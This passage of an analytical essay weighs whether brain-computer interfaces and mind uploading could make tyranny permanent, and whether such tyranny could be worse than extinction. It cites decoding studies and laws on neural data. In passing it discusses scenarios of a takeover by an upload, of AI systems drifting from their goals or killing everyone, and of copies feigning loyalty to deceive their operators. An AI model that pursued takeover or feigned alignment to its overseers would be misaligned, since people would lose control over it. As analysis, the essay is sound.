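where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct text. The second version averaged 39%, or about four errors in a ten-word sentence. The best participant's rate was 22%, as The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports. Here, pooling people did help: *Text Without Typing* gives a median error rate of 47.8% when the software learned from everybody and 66.5% when it learned from one person at a time.

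Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says the system can decode in real time, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it cannot. The system cannot decode anything from a person who keeps his hands still.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to reading private thought. Its four participants had severe paralysis and electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. Inner speech, the silent voice many people hear when they think in words, produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern that appeared when they tried to speak aloud. Three participants used a decoder that turned silently spoken sentences into text in real time.

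| System | Participants | Data from each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories heard in fMRI, 2023 | 3 | 16 hours of listening | Gist close about half the time |
| Transfer between people, Tang and Huth | 3 | 70 minutes of silent film | Just over half the score of a decoder trained on 10 hours |
| Typing with MEG, 2026 | 9 | 10 hours of typing | 39% of words wrong on average |
| Inner speech, 50-word vocabulary, Kunz and colleagues | 3 | Up to an hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempts to speak | 14–33% of words wrong |
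| Inner speech, 125,000-word vocabulary, Kunz and colleagues | 2 | The same | 26–54% of words wrong |

The volunteers in these inner-speech tests repeated sentences on cue, but Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they had not prompted. One woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was remembering them, the researchers could decode the directions from her brain recordings more accurately than chance. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember or a drawn line to copy, presumably because she did not need words for those tasks. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, a decoder that could output only numbers produced increasing numbers.

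Free thought was much harder to decode, and Kunz and colleagues could not recover complete, intelligible sentences from it. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, the software produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the words were mostly gibberish. The woman in the arrow task could also weaken the signal by memorising the arrows as pictures, which gave her some ability to hide her thoughts even from electrodes in her brain.

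Attempted speech is easier to decode. In 2024 one of the four, a man with the motor neurone disease ALS, reached 97.5% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary when he tried to speak aloud. He wanted to be understood and practised with the system for months.

*Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* found inner speech outside the motor cortex, but it tested only eight words in two people, and the decoder was right 79% of the time for one and 23% for the other. Yang and Duan (2026) report in *MEG2text* that their software, which doesn't require surgery, put the right word among its ten best guesses 64% of the time. Choosing ten likely words is easier than writing a sentence, and Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, against pooling scores from such different tasks. Several of them work for a company called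 Uploading Inc, and the survey looks ahead to devices for "bidirectional cognitive exchange".

### Whether a decoder could find a hidden dissident

Rafferty writes that brain reading would detect dissent "without fail", but no published result comes close to this. Existing decoders recover words that people are hearing, typing or silently pronouncing, but a person who hates the government spends most of the day thinking about other things. Even if a decoder detected somebody imagining the ruler's death, it would not show whether he was plotting, daydreaming or remembering a film.

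An interrogator could raise a subject and test whether a suspect's brain recognises details that only the culprit should know. Some police forces have tried this. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a student, Aditi Sharma, of murder after prosecutors relied partly on an EEG test of this kind. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that police could not impose such tests without consent. Recognition tests are closer to practical use than mind reading because they do not have to decode sentences, but a witness or newspaper reader may also recognise the details.

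Even a mediocre brain test would have some value as a second screening of the million or so people, 9,900 of them plotters, whom the first test flagged in the earlier example. If the brain test were right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 109,000 people under suspicion. The share of plotters among the suspects would rise from 1% to 8%, but more than nine in ten would still be innocent.

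Brain scanners might also frighten people whether or not they worked. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's view that people who know others can observe their thinking will begin to censor their thoughts as well as their speech. A ruler could encourage this by exaggerating what the scanners could do, but too many public false alarms would weaken the deterrent.

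### What stimulation does to mood, pain and motivation

Much of the evidence on mood comes from patients who had electrodes implanted for another reason. In 1999 French doctors described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they sent current through one of her electrodes, she began to cry within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. The despair lifted less than two minutes after they switched the current off.

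Producing a good mood that lasts has proved harder. In a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, published in 2017, surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients but left the current off in a third of them for six months. About 20% of the stimulated patients improved markedly, compared with 17% of the others. Tuning the stimulation to each patient may work better. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco relieved one woman's depression after spending days finding a signal that tracked her symptoms and a place where stimulation helped. But doctors often fail to raise the mood of even willing patients at all, so *Superintelligence, Superintimate* goes too far in claiming that there are no practical obstacles between this sort of therapy and "nudging".

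Brain stimulation can relieve some kinds of chronic pain, but it can also cause pain. A French team stimulated the brains of 164 epilepsy patients more than 4,000 times and produced pain only about 1% of the time, nearly always when the electrode was in or beside one fold deep in the brain. A torturer who targeted that area would be much more likely to cause pain.

Brain stimulation can also change motivation. At Stanford in 2013, doctors stimulated a region near the middle of the brain in two epilepsy patients. Both felt that a challenge was coming and that they were determined to get through it. In a notorious American experiment of 1972, researchers gave a man a button that stimulated a pleasure-related area of his brain. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when they took it away.

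These cases support part of what Rafferty says, but his claims about conditioning rest on weaker evidence. Two of the studies he cites used mice with neurons genetically altered to respond to light. One source he cites on evoking pain and emotion is a book from 1969.

A ruler who only wants to inflict pain does not need access to the brain. American prisons and courts have used remote-controlled stun belts since the 1990s. A BCI would let the wearer's thoughts trigger the pain, but it would have to read them extremely accurately. If a device checked for disloyalty once a minute for 16 hours a day, and wrongly detected it once in 1,000 checks, a perfectly loyal person would be shocked by mistake about once a day.

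People also have limited control over what comes to mind. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues, people who tried not to think of a white bear thought of it more than once a minute. A device that punished thoughts about rebellion might therefore keep reminding people of it. Over time, they might also learn to think about rebellion in ways the decoder missed, and its operators would have to keep retraining it. Punishment could still make people too frightened to act, which may be all a ruler wants.

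### From a mood to a belief

Preventing disloyalty, rather than punishing it, would require far more than control over mood. A Dutch man who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder suddenly became devoted to the singer Johnny Cash, who had never much interested him. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. So stimulation can change what a person likes, and even produce a liking for one particular individual. But nobody had planned this, and his doctors did not know how to produce the same devotion in another patient, much less direct it towards a political leader.

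To deliberately attach a feeling to a particular person, a device would have to detect when its user was thinking about that person and stimulate pleasure at that moment. Something like this has worked in mice. In 2013 researchers at MIT labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored one box. They reactivated those neurons while giving the mouse shocks in another box, and it later froze with fear in the first box, where it had never been shocked. The method required genetic changes and light fibres in the brain, and it attached only a simple fear to the memory.

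Belief in a leader is more complicated, because someone who thinks that a president deserves to rule also has views about what he has done, who opposes him and which orders to obey. If an implant made a woman feel warmly towards the president, she would still remember that his police had taken her brother, and might reasonably blame the implant for the feeling. No published experiment has used brain stimulation to create a political belief or loyalty to a particular leader.

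Soviet psychiatrists altered dissidents' minds with drugs, a cruder method than brain-computer interfaces. They gave the mathematician Leonid Plyushch heavy doses of antipsychotics for years, which left him barely able to read or write. The drugs kept him quiet but did not make him loyal to the Soviet government, which he went on criticising after he was allowed to leave for France in 1976 and recovered.

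Rafferty could reply that feelings change beliefs over time, as people look for reasons to justify what they feel. A regime that implanted children would also have fewer old memories to overcome. And a ruler might settle for passivity, particularly if machines did the work, since an implant that removed anger or initiative would be much simpler than one that produced devotion.

### Who would have to accept the devices

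A ruler who wanted to put brain implants in a whole population of 100 million would need 10,000 surgical teams working for ten years, if each team could operate on 1,000 people a year. If one operation in 100 caused serious bleeding, roughly the rate for deep brain stimulation, the programme would seriously injure a million people. Robots might reduce both the surgeons' work and the number of injuries, and Elon Musk's company Neuralink already uses one to insert its electrodes.

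External scanners avoid surgery but are scarce. Training decoders on sixteen hours of fMRI from each of 100 million people would take about 180,000 scanners running day and night for a year. Even one hour per person would require more than 11,000. The decoder would also work only while the person was inside the scanner.

Training the technology on a small group would take far less time. With a single scanner, a ruler could give an hour of training to each of the 10,000 senior officers and officials best placed to overthrow him in 14 months, and he could make the scan a condition of promotion. Soldiers could be ordered to undergo scans, and prisoners would have the least power to refuse them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites research showing that both the United States and China see military uses for BCIs. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that some Chinese companies and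 military units were monitoring people's emotions with sensors in their caps, although scientists doubted that such equipment could measure much.

Rafferty expects most people to acquire the devices voluntarily. Companies would sell implants for health and convenience and keep the data to improve their products, and governments would then demand access. He also expects devices that now read only speech areas to expand to other parts of the brain, because that would make them more useful. So far, though, implants have gone to seriously ill patients, and consumer headsets use EEG, with which even Meta's laboratory got two out of three letters wrong.

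The experiments with arrows and counting show that *Superintelligence, Superintimate* is too optimistic in suggesting that speech implants are a limited threat to privacy because they read the motor cortex and leave private thoughts elsewhere "untouched". To protect users, Kunz and colleagues trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence and built another that stayed locked until the user silently spoke a password, which it handled correctly 98.75% of the time. Both protections are in the software, so whoever controls the software can remove them.

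BCIs would add little for a dictator with reliable robot guards and would be most useful to one who still depends on human soldiers and officials. But he would have to persuade or force those people to accept the devices. If they realised that they would never be able to refuse an order again, they would have a strong reason to remove him before their operations.

### Devices that fail and devices under attack

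Implants are not yet reliable enough for a regime to depend on. Within weeks of Neuralink's first human operation, in January 2024, most of the implant's threads had pulled out of the patient's brain, and the company had to rewrite the software to compensate for the lost signals. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains that tiredness, new medicines and ageing electrodes can also lead a decoder to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

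Rafferty hopes that outsiders might free people by attacking the implants. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, could disable every implant in an area. He thinks implants will remain vulnerable because full shielding would be bulky and would cut them off from other devices. But the same pulse could wreck hospitals and water pumps, and a ruler could keep spare implants underground to replace the damaged ones. Hackers could be more selective, but they could help the ruler's enemies as easily as his subjects. A foreign power that broke into his generals' implants might take over his army, so a cautious ruler might refuse to connect the people he most wants to control.

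### Whether freer countries would stop mattering

Caplan's dilemma concerns a few possible successors, so a ruler could escape it without putting implants in everyone. He could send a few trusted officials abroad and scan them when they returned. Repeated scans might reveal that an official had lost his faith, but he would have to think about it in the scanner, and he would know what the scan was for.

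Using an implant to make an official permanently loyal raises the question of who would control the implant after the ruler dies. Khrushchev denounced Stalin only after Stalin was dead. If a new leader could adjust his own implant, he could switch it off. If somebody else adjusted it, that person would have power over the leader, and the regime would have to ensure that person's loyalty instead. The ruler could have an AI system control the implants, but then the regime's permanence would depend on whether the AI kept its goals, as it would without any implants.

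An implant could also make officials worse at their jobs. A general who could not admire a foreign army might underestimate it. Rafferty is probably right that good BCIs would make contact with freer countries less dangerous for a tyranny. His claim that regimes would be "internally stable forever" depends on near-perfect mind reading, control over beliefs as well as moods, and a controller who never changes his mind.

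### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case against the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the case. He had bought one of Emotiv's EEG headsets, and the company stored his brain data on its servers. Emotiv argued that he had agreed to its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device before further sales.

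The ruling established that general terms of use do not amount to specific consent for research. But it concerned one customer and a foreign company, and did not test whether the courts could stop the Chilean state from reading people's brains.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against monitoring employees with the technology or using it on healthy children.

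In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to cover neural data in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's changes taking effect in July 2026. California protects data from nerves anywhere in the body, while Connecticut protects only data from the brain and spinal cord. Connecticut's law therefore leaves out wristbands that read nerve signals to muscles, such as the one Meta began selling in 2025. Colorado's law applies only to data that companies use to identify people. A bill that three senators introduced in September 2025 would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data privacy. These laws mainly govern companies and would do little to restrain a government that wanted the data for its own purposes.

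Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful AI manipulation that people cannot perceive, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as one possible means. The act does not apply to systems for military, defence or national security purposes, where compulsion would be most likely to begin. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought without exceptions, even in an emergency, but a state can belong to it without complying, as North Korea has since 1981.

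Controlling exports would also be difficult. Rafferty notes that BCIs need no rare material like enriched uranium, and that other countries could reverse-engineer consumer products. He has somewhat more hope for a social stigma against non-medical devices. He also suggests encouraging good external devices that only read brain activity to reduce demand for implants, though he concedes that their success might increase it instead.

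Limits built into brain implants could outlast the government that required them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that implants should decode signals inside the device and transmit only the intended words or commands, that stimulators should stay within approved limits, and that commercial devices should read only areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to more. A later dictator could repeal these rules in a day, but he would have to operate again on everyone with an implant if their electrodes covered only the speech areas and their devices had no way to send out raw recordings or deliver stronger currents.

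## Control over uploaded minds

Uploading means copying a brain's structure and function into a computer so that the mind runs there. Nobody has yet uploaded an animal or a person. Uploading matters for permanent tyranny because an uploaded person would depend on a computer for every perception and thought. Whoever ran the computer would have more power over that person than any jailer has had. By contrast, a brain implant reaches only parts of a brain, and its wearer can still run away or die.

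### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software would follow each neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Researchers would then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run them together on a computer connected to a robot or a simulated body. Slicing destroys the brain, so the original person would have to die. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) also describes replacing the brain bit by bit with artificial parts.

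*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the brain processes that cause them. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model could copy her style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

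Scientists have made the most progress with mapping. The first wiring map, in 1986, covered a worm with about 300 neurons. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped a whole adult fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. In September 2026 another team published a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe this as the largest brain map so far, and say that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

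Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched videos, then cut that tissue into nearly 28,000 sections and photographed them over six months. Their map has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have checked only some of the neurons for errors. The largest comparable human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

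Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, compared with $16,500 for the worm. At that rate, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates suggest that human emulation might be feasible by mid-century. That looks early, given that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. But much of the fall in cost came from AI doing work that people used to do, so better AI could bring the date forward.

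### From a wiring map to a working emulation

A wiring map records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It omits, among other things, the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain without these data, by giving every neuron the same properties and using one constant to convert synapse counts into connection strengths. The model correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, so the wiring alone carries a good deal of information.

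To find the missing properties, researchers have to observe neurons in a living brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each signal, and doing so for a whole mammal may be physically impractical. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore hope to use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. It is unknown whether these inferences would be accurate enough to preserve a particular person's memories and loyalties.

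People can easily mistake a map of a brain's wiring for a mind. In March 2026, for example, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that they had uploaded a fruit fly. But the brain model in the video, which was Shiu's, only sent commands such as "go forward" to a virtual body that other researchers had already programmed to walk. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script, such as one that made the fly groom when it was dusty, would have produced much the same video. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

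Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The experiment showed that lifelike walking is no evidence that somebody has emulated a fly, since a model of a worm's brain can produce it too. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, told The Transmitter that the company's virtual fly was not a full copy.

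### What the operator could do

If human uploads existed, their operator, meaning whoever controlled the computer they ran on, could be a company, a government or an AI system.

The operator could inspect an upload's whole brain, which would make it harder for an imprisoned upload to keep his thoughts to himself. Training a decoder to read thoughts from brain activity would be much easier than it is today, because the operator could play words into the upload's simulated ears for thousands of hours without anyone having to lie still in a scanner.

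Pausing uploaded minds would give a ruler more time to respond to dissent. Ceaușescu was executed four days after a crowd booed him at a rally. An operator could pause an uploaded crowd as soon as it started booing, spend a month deciding what to do, and restart it without anyone in the crowd noticing the gap.

Tyrants sometimes spare people because they cannot replace them. Stalin's police put aircraft designers to work in prison because the state needed their skills. An operator with a saved copy of an uploaded designer could punish or delete her and still use her skills by running the copy. Resetting her to the saved copy would also erase her memory of what he had done, so she could not grow wary of him or warn anyone else.

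Editing uploaded minds would remove whatever protection people get from minds being hard to change. It is the most speculative of these powers, because an operator can copy a brain without understanding how it stores beliefs. Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave uploads impaired or mentally ill. But the operator could test each change on a copy, delete the copies where it failed and keep the few where it worked.

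By speeding up an uploaded mind, a jailer could make it serve a sentence longer than his own lifetime. At 1,000 times normal speed, an upload would live through a ten-year sentence in less than four days. A ruler could also benefit from slowing uploads down. An opponent running at a thousandth of normal speed would experience the coming year as less than nine hours, and could hardly lead a movement.

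An uploaded mind confined to a simulated world could not get help from outside. East Germans could watch West German television, and some escaped over the border. An upload would see only what the operator sent it. It would have no reliable way to tell whether a friend who suggested a plot against the regime was a real person, or whether the regime had already fallen.

The operator could also prevent an upload from dying. Death has limited every tyranny so far, because a torturer cannot hurt a dead victim, and a prisoner who is willing to die can refuse any demand. In 1981 ten Irish republicans starved themselves to death in a prison in Northern Ireland, and the British government conceded some of their demands soon after the strike ended. An upload could not starve itself, because it would not need food. If it found another way to destroy itself, the operator could restore a copy saved before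 the attempt, which would not remember it.

These powers would be expensive at first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, a single upload would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the 288-gigabyte AI chips available in 2025. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

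### Ten thousand tries at persuasion

Copying and resetting would be most dangerous in combination. Suppose a government has uploaded a dissident and wants her support. It has a method of persuasion that succeeds only once in 1,000 tries. After each failure it restores her to the state she was in before the conversation, and tries a slightly different version. The chance that at least one of 10,000 tries succeeds is

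$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

The interrogation would have an even chance of success after 693 tries. No copy remembers the earlier failures, so each one meets the interrogator as if for the first time. A human prisoner who heard one new argument a day would need 27 years to hear 10,000, and he would realize what the interrogator was doing long before then. If each conversation lasted an hour, an upload running at normal speed would get through all 10,000 in 14 months, and one running 1,000 times faster would take ten hours. At the faster speed, the interrogator would have to be an AI or another upload to keep up.

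The operator could also build up a large change from small ones. Suppose a single conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning the dissident into an informer, but the change can also happen in three stages, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If the operator saved a copy of her after each successful stage and continued from there, it would take about 3,000 tries on average instead of a billion. Shulman describes the same procedure for training workers. An employer would try different lessons on thousands or millions of copies and start the next round from the best performers.

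The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeating the same conversation with the same saved copy would produce the same result, so the operator has to change something each time. Some people may also be impossible to persuade with any version of the method. If there were a 20% chance that the dissident was one of them, the overall chance of success could not exceed 80%, however many attempts the operator made.

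Some copies might also only pretend to convert. If one unconvinced copy in 100 did so, 10,000 tries would produce about 100 pretenders and only ten real converts. The operator could separate them by offering fresh copies of each apparent convert chances to betray the regime. If a pretender took such a chance one time in ten, 44 varied tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it, and no copy would remember an earlier test. A secret such as a password would be easier to get than loyalty because the operator could check at once whether it worked.

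### Uploads as subjects, staff and rulers

A regime could create uploads by scanning prisoners, but people might also choose to be uploaded in the hope of living longer. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy in which uploads do nearly all the work. Because good workers are cheap to copy, their wages fall to about the cost of running them. These uploads would depend on whoever owned the computers even if nobody had intended tyranny, and a tyrant who later took over the computers would control all of them at once.

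Uploads could also do the work of the soldiers and officials who have sometimes refused orders. Shulman describes "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A government could test copies of a trusted person in staged situations, then copy the best saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, before he could change his mind. Shulman warns that this could produce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", though he adds that the same staff could enforce a liberal constitution. If General Xu had been an upload, his superiors could have restored a copy saved before he had any doubts, or tried 10,000 wordings of the order.

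Such staff might also be willing to fight wars that people would avoid. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. The idea would horrify people who valued their own lives, but uploads who were used to deletion might consider it routine, since the survivors could replace the dead as soon as they had new computers.

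A ruler who did not know how to give an AI the goals he wanted could instead upload and copy a person who already had them. This was a stronger reason for worry in 2010 than it is now, because AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. A ruler would probably have capable AI staff long before he had uploaded staff, and would need uploads mainly if he didn't trust the AI.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson disputes much of Shulman's argument. He says organisations have always found it hard to make large numbers of people share values, and that people with the same values can still coordinate badly. Copies doing different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they had learned into one mind. A state that kept replacing its staff with fresh copies of one person would therefore innovate less than its rivals. This is a good objection when the state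 has rivals, but a world government would have none.

The ruler's choice of whom to copy would also matter a great deal. A commenter on Hanson's post notes that shared values don't help if the copies are all psychopaths. If a dictator staffed his government with copies of himself, each copy might think he should be in charge.

He could instead become an upload to escape old age. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a "take-over by a transcending upload", in which uploads arrive before human-level AI. An early upload runs faster than everyone else and finds ways to make itself more intelligent, and each improvement helps it find the next. If this happened suddenly, one person could become far more capable than the rest of humanity, stop anyone else from uploading, and shape the future to suit himself. This scenario depends on improvements being easy to find, but Shulman expects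 most changes to do damage, which is a reason to doubt it.

An uploaded ruler would not die of old age. But like a leader with an implant, he would be vulnerable to whoever controlled the hardware. A disloyal technician could pause him, edit him, or keep him in a simulation where he believed he was still giving orders.

### If one of the assumptions is false

The worry about uploads rests on three assumptions: emulation is feasible, uploads are conscious, and a copy is either the same person or at least someone who matters. The danger changes considerably depending on which is false.

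If emulation is impossible, nobody could hold uploaded prisoners, and a ruler would have to rely on AI and on people. A weaker form of the reset example would still be possible, because a government could train a language model on a dissident's messages and try out arguments on it, as it might on the diary model. But an argument that worked on the model might well fail on her, and she would remember hearing it.

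Philosophers disagree about whether uploads would be conscious. John Searle compared the idea that they would be conscious to expecting a computer simulation of a storm to make people wet. David Chalmers defends machine consciousness by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. Her behaviour would stay the same throughout. If she ended up with no experiences, either they faded while she kept insisting that nothing had changed, or they vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron. Chalmers finds both implausible. The argument is attractive, but someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of can accept that her experiences would fade.

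If uploads had no experiences, an operator could not make them suffer. But uploaded staff would be just as dangerous, because, as Shulman points out, emulations could replace human workers whether or not they had mental states. A government could still extract a dead dissident's secrets from her copy and use them against her friends. And if most people had uploaded themselves in the hope of living for ever, humanity would be close to extinction without anybody realising it. Where it is uncertain whether emulated animals have experiences, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggests treating them as though they had the same mental life as real ones.

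An upload might also be conscious without being the person whose brain was scanned. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that strict survival mattered less than whether someone in the future would have the right psychological connections to the person, such as memories and intentions.

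Someone who thinks that a copy is a different person could still escape a tyrant by dying. Threats to torture her copy would frighten her less, though many people would give in to save a stranger, let alone someone who shared all their memories. The copy would suffer just as much even if it were a new person who was mistaken about its past.

### Protections against the operator

The simplest protection would be for uploads to own the computers they run on. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in processor time, and destabilising if processor time were easy to steal. Hanson likewise thinks that uploads would need property rights to keep copies of other uploads from enslaving them. Property rights could protect uploads from thieves and companies, but the police who enforce those rights might work for the government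 that the upload fears. An upload would also struggle to hide, since thousands of chips need a building and a lot of electricity.

Legal personhood would make it a crime to delete or copy an upload without its consent. If a government ignored its own laws, personhood would protect uploads no better than human rights law protects people under such governments now. If personhood also gave every copy a vote, a would-be ruler could win an election by making ten million copies of one loyal supporter.

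If uploads had a right to shut themselves down, they could once again escape control by dying, but only if the operator had kept no backup. An upload could not know whether a backup existed, and outside inspectors could not easily prove that none did. Hanson suggests that uploads could agree on the terms of a copy's life, including when it ends, before anyone makes the copy. But consent offers little protection to an upload that the operator can reset. If an upload refused a contract 999 times out of 1,000, the operator could keep resetting it until it signed, then show a court the signature and delete every record of the refusals.

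Encryption could give an upload some protection even from a dishonest operator. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, although it currently slows most calculations enormously. It could stop an operator from reading an upload's thoughts or making precise edits. The operator could still pause the upload, copy the encrypted file, or restore an earlier version, because none of these requires understanding the contents. He could also cut the channels the upload would need to communicate with the outside world.

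To prevent secret resets, somebody other than the operator would have to keep a record of how long the upload had been running and refuse to help start an older version. Several organisations in different countries could each hold part of the key that an upload needs to run, so that no operator could start a copy alone. This would protect people only while those organisations stayed independent, and a single world government could take over all of them.

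## Worse than extinction: the argument from suffering

An uploaded prisoner who can neither escape nor die might have been better off if nobody had made the copy. Some writers think permanent total control could put humanity as a whole in that position, so that extinction would have been the lesser evil. The argument has four premises:

1. If humanity dies out, the future contains roughly nothing good or bad.
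2. A permanently controlled world could contain more bad than good.
3. Such a world could hold billions of people and last for many thousands of years.
4. Nobody could escape from it, so no better age would follow to make up for it.

If all this is true, the controlled world has a value far below zero, and extinction would be better. But the argument covers only one possible kind of tyranny, and doesn't include an estimate of how likely a permanent tyranny is to be of that kind.

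Writers have more often asserted than argued that permanent totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan concedes that totalitarianism would probably leave most people alive, as even the Khmer Rouge did, but writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". His only support is a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which a torturer promises a world of ever more pain. Because the passage is fiction, it isn't evidence that a real ruler would want such a world or could sustain it.

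The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report for policymakers, is just as brief on this point, saying only that a long future under a particularly brutal world state "could arguably be worse than complete extinction".

80,000 Hours thinks a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse, because future generations would lose the chance of a good future. But extinction would take away the same chance, so this reason supports "as bad" and not "worse". A magazine article that Annabaa (2020) republished adds the missing step, that a future with negative value is worse than one with no value.

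The same article reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute in London, calls the worst such futures suffering risks, or s-risks. Its definition requires suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. One common estimate is that about 117 billion people have ever lived. If they lived 30 years on average, they lived 3.5 trillion years in total. A regime with ten billion subjects would need 350 years to match that total, so a tyranny confined to Earth would have to last thousands of years to count as an s-risk.

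### What extinction would leave

Extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it. In *The Misanthropic Magisterium*, Caplan quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how easily people forget this. Yudkowsky noticed that people who would never hurt a child can hear about a threat to all of humanity and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

Even so, the suffering of the dying would be small compared with that of a long tyranny. Suppose each of ten billion people took a month to die, and that month was a hundred times as bad as a month under the regime. Their total suffering would equal that of the same number of people living under the regime for a little over eight years.

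*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) notes that on many moral views extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents all later generations. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because a few survivors could rebuild and have descendants for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support a billion people for that long, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake.

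A truly permanent tyranny would destroy this good future as surely as extinction would, so the loss of that future does not make either outcome worse than the other. If the tyranny might end, the chance of still reaching that future is the strongest reason to prefer tyranny to extinction.

Other life complicates the assumption that extinction leaves nothing. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of which would have no successors if people died out. Wild animals would probably survive for hundreds of millions of years, and philosophers disagree about whether their lives contain more pleasure or more pain. But wild animals would also survive under an Earthbound tyranny, so they affect the comparison less than one might expect from their numbers. Farmed animals affect it more, because a regime that farmed them would add their suffering to that of its human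 subjects.

Another intelligent species might also evolve, but Bostrom thinks this is very far from certain, particularly if the catastrophe killed the great apes too. Even if one did, that species might not have the qualities people value.

The cause of the extinction also matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if AI systems killed everyone, a civilisation that humans had started would still exist. The machines might spread through space and create happy minds, miserable ones or none at all. Extinction leaves roughly nothing only if it is caused by something like an asteroid or an engineered disease.

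### Bad lives and lives worse than none

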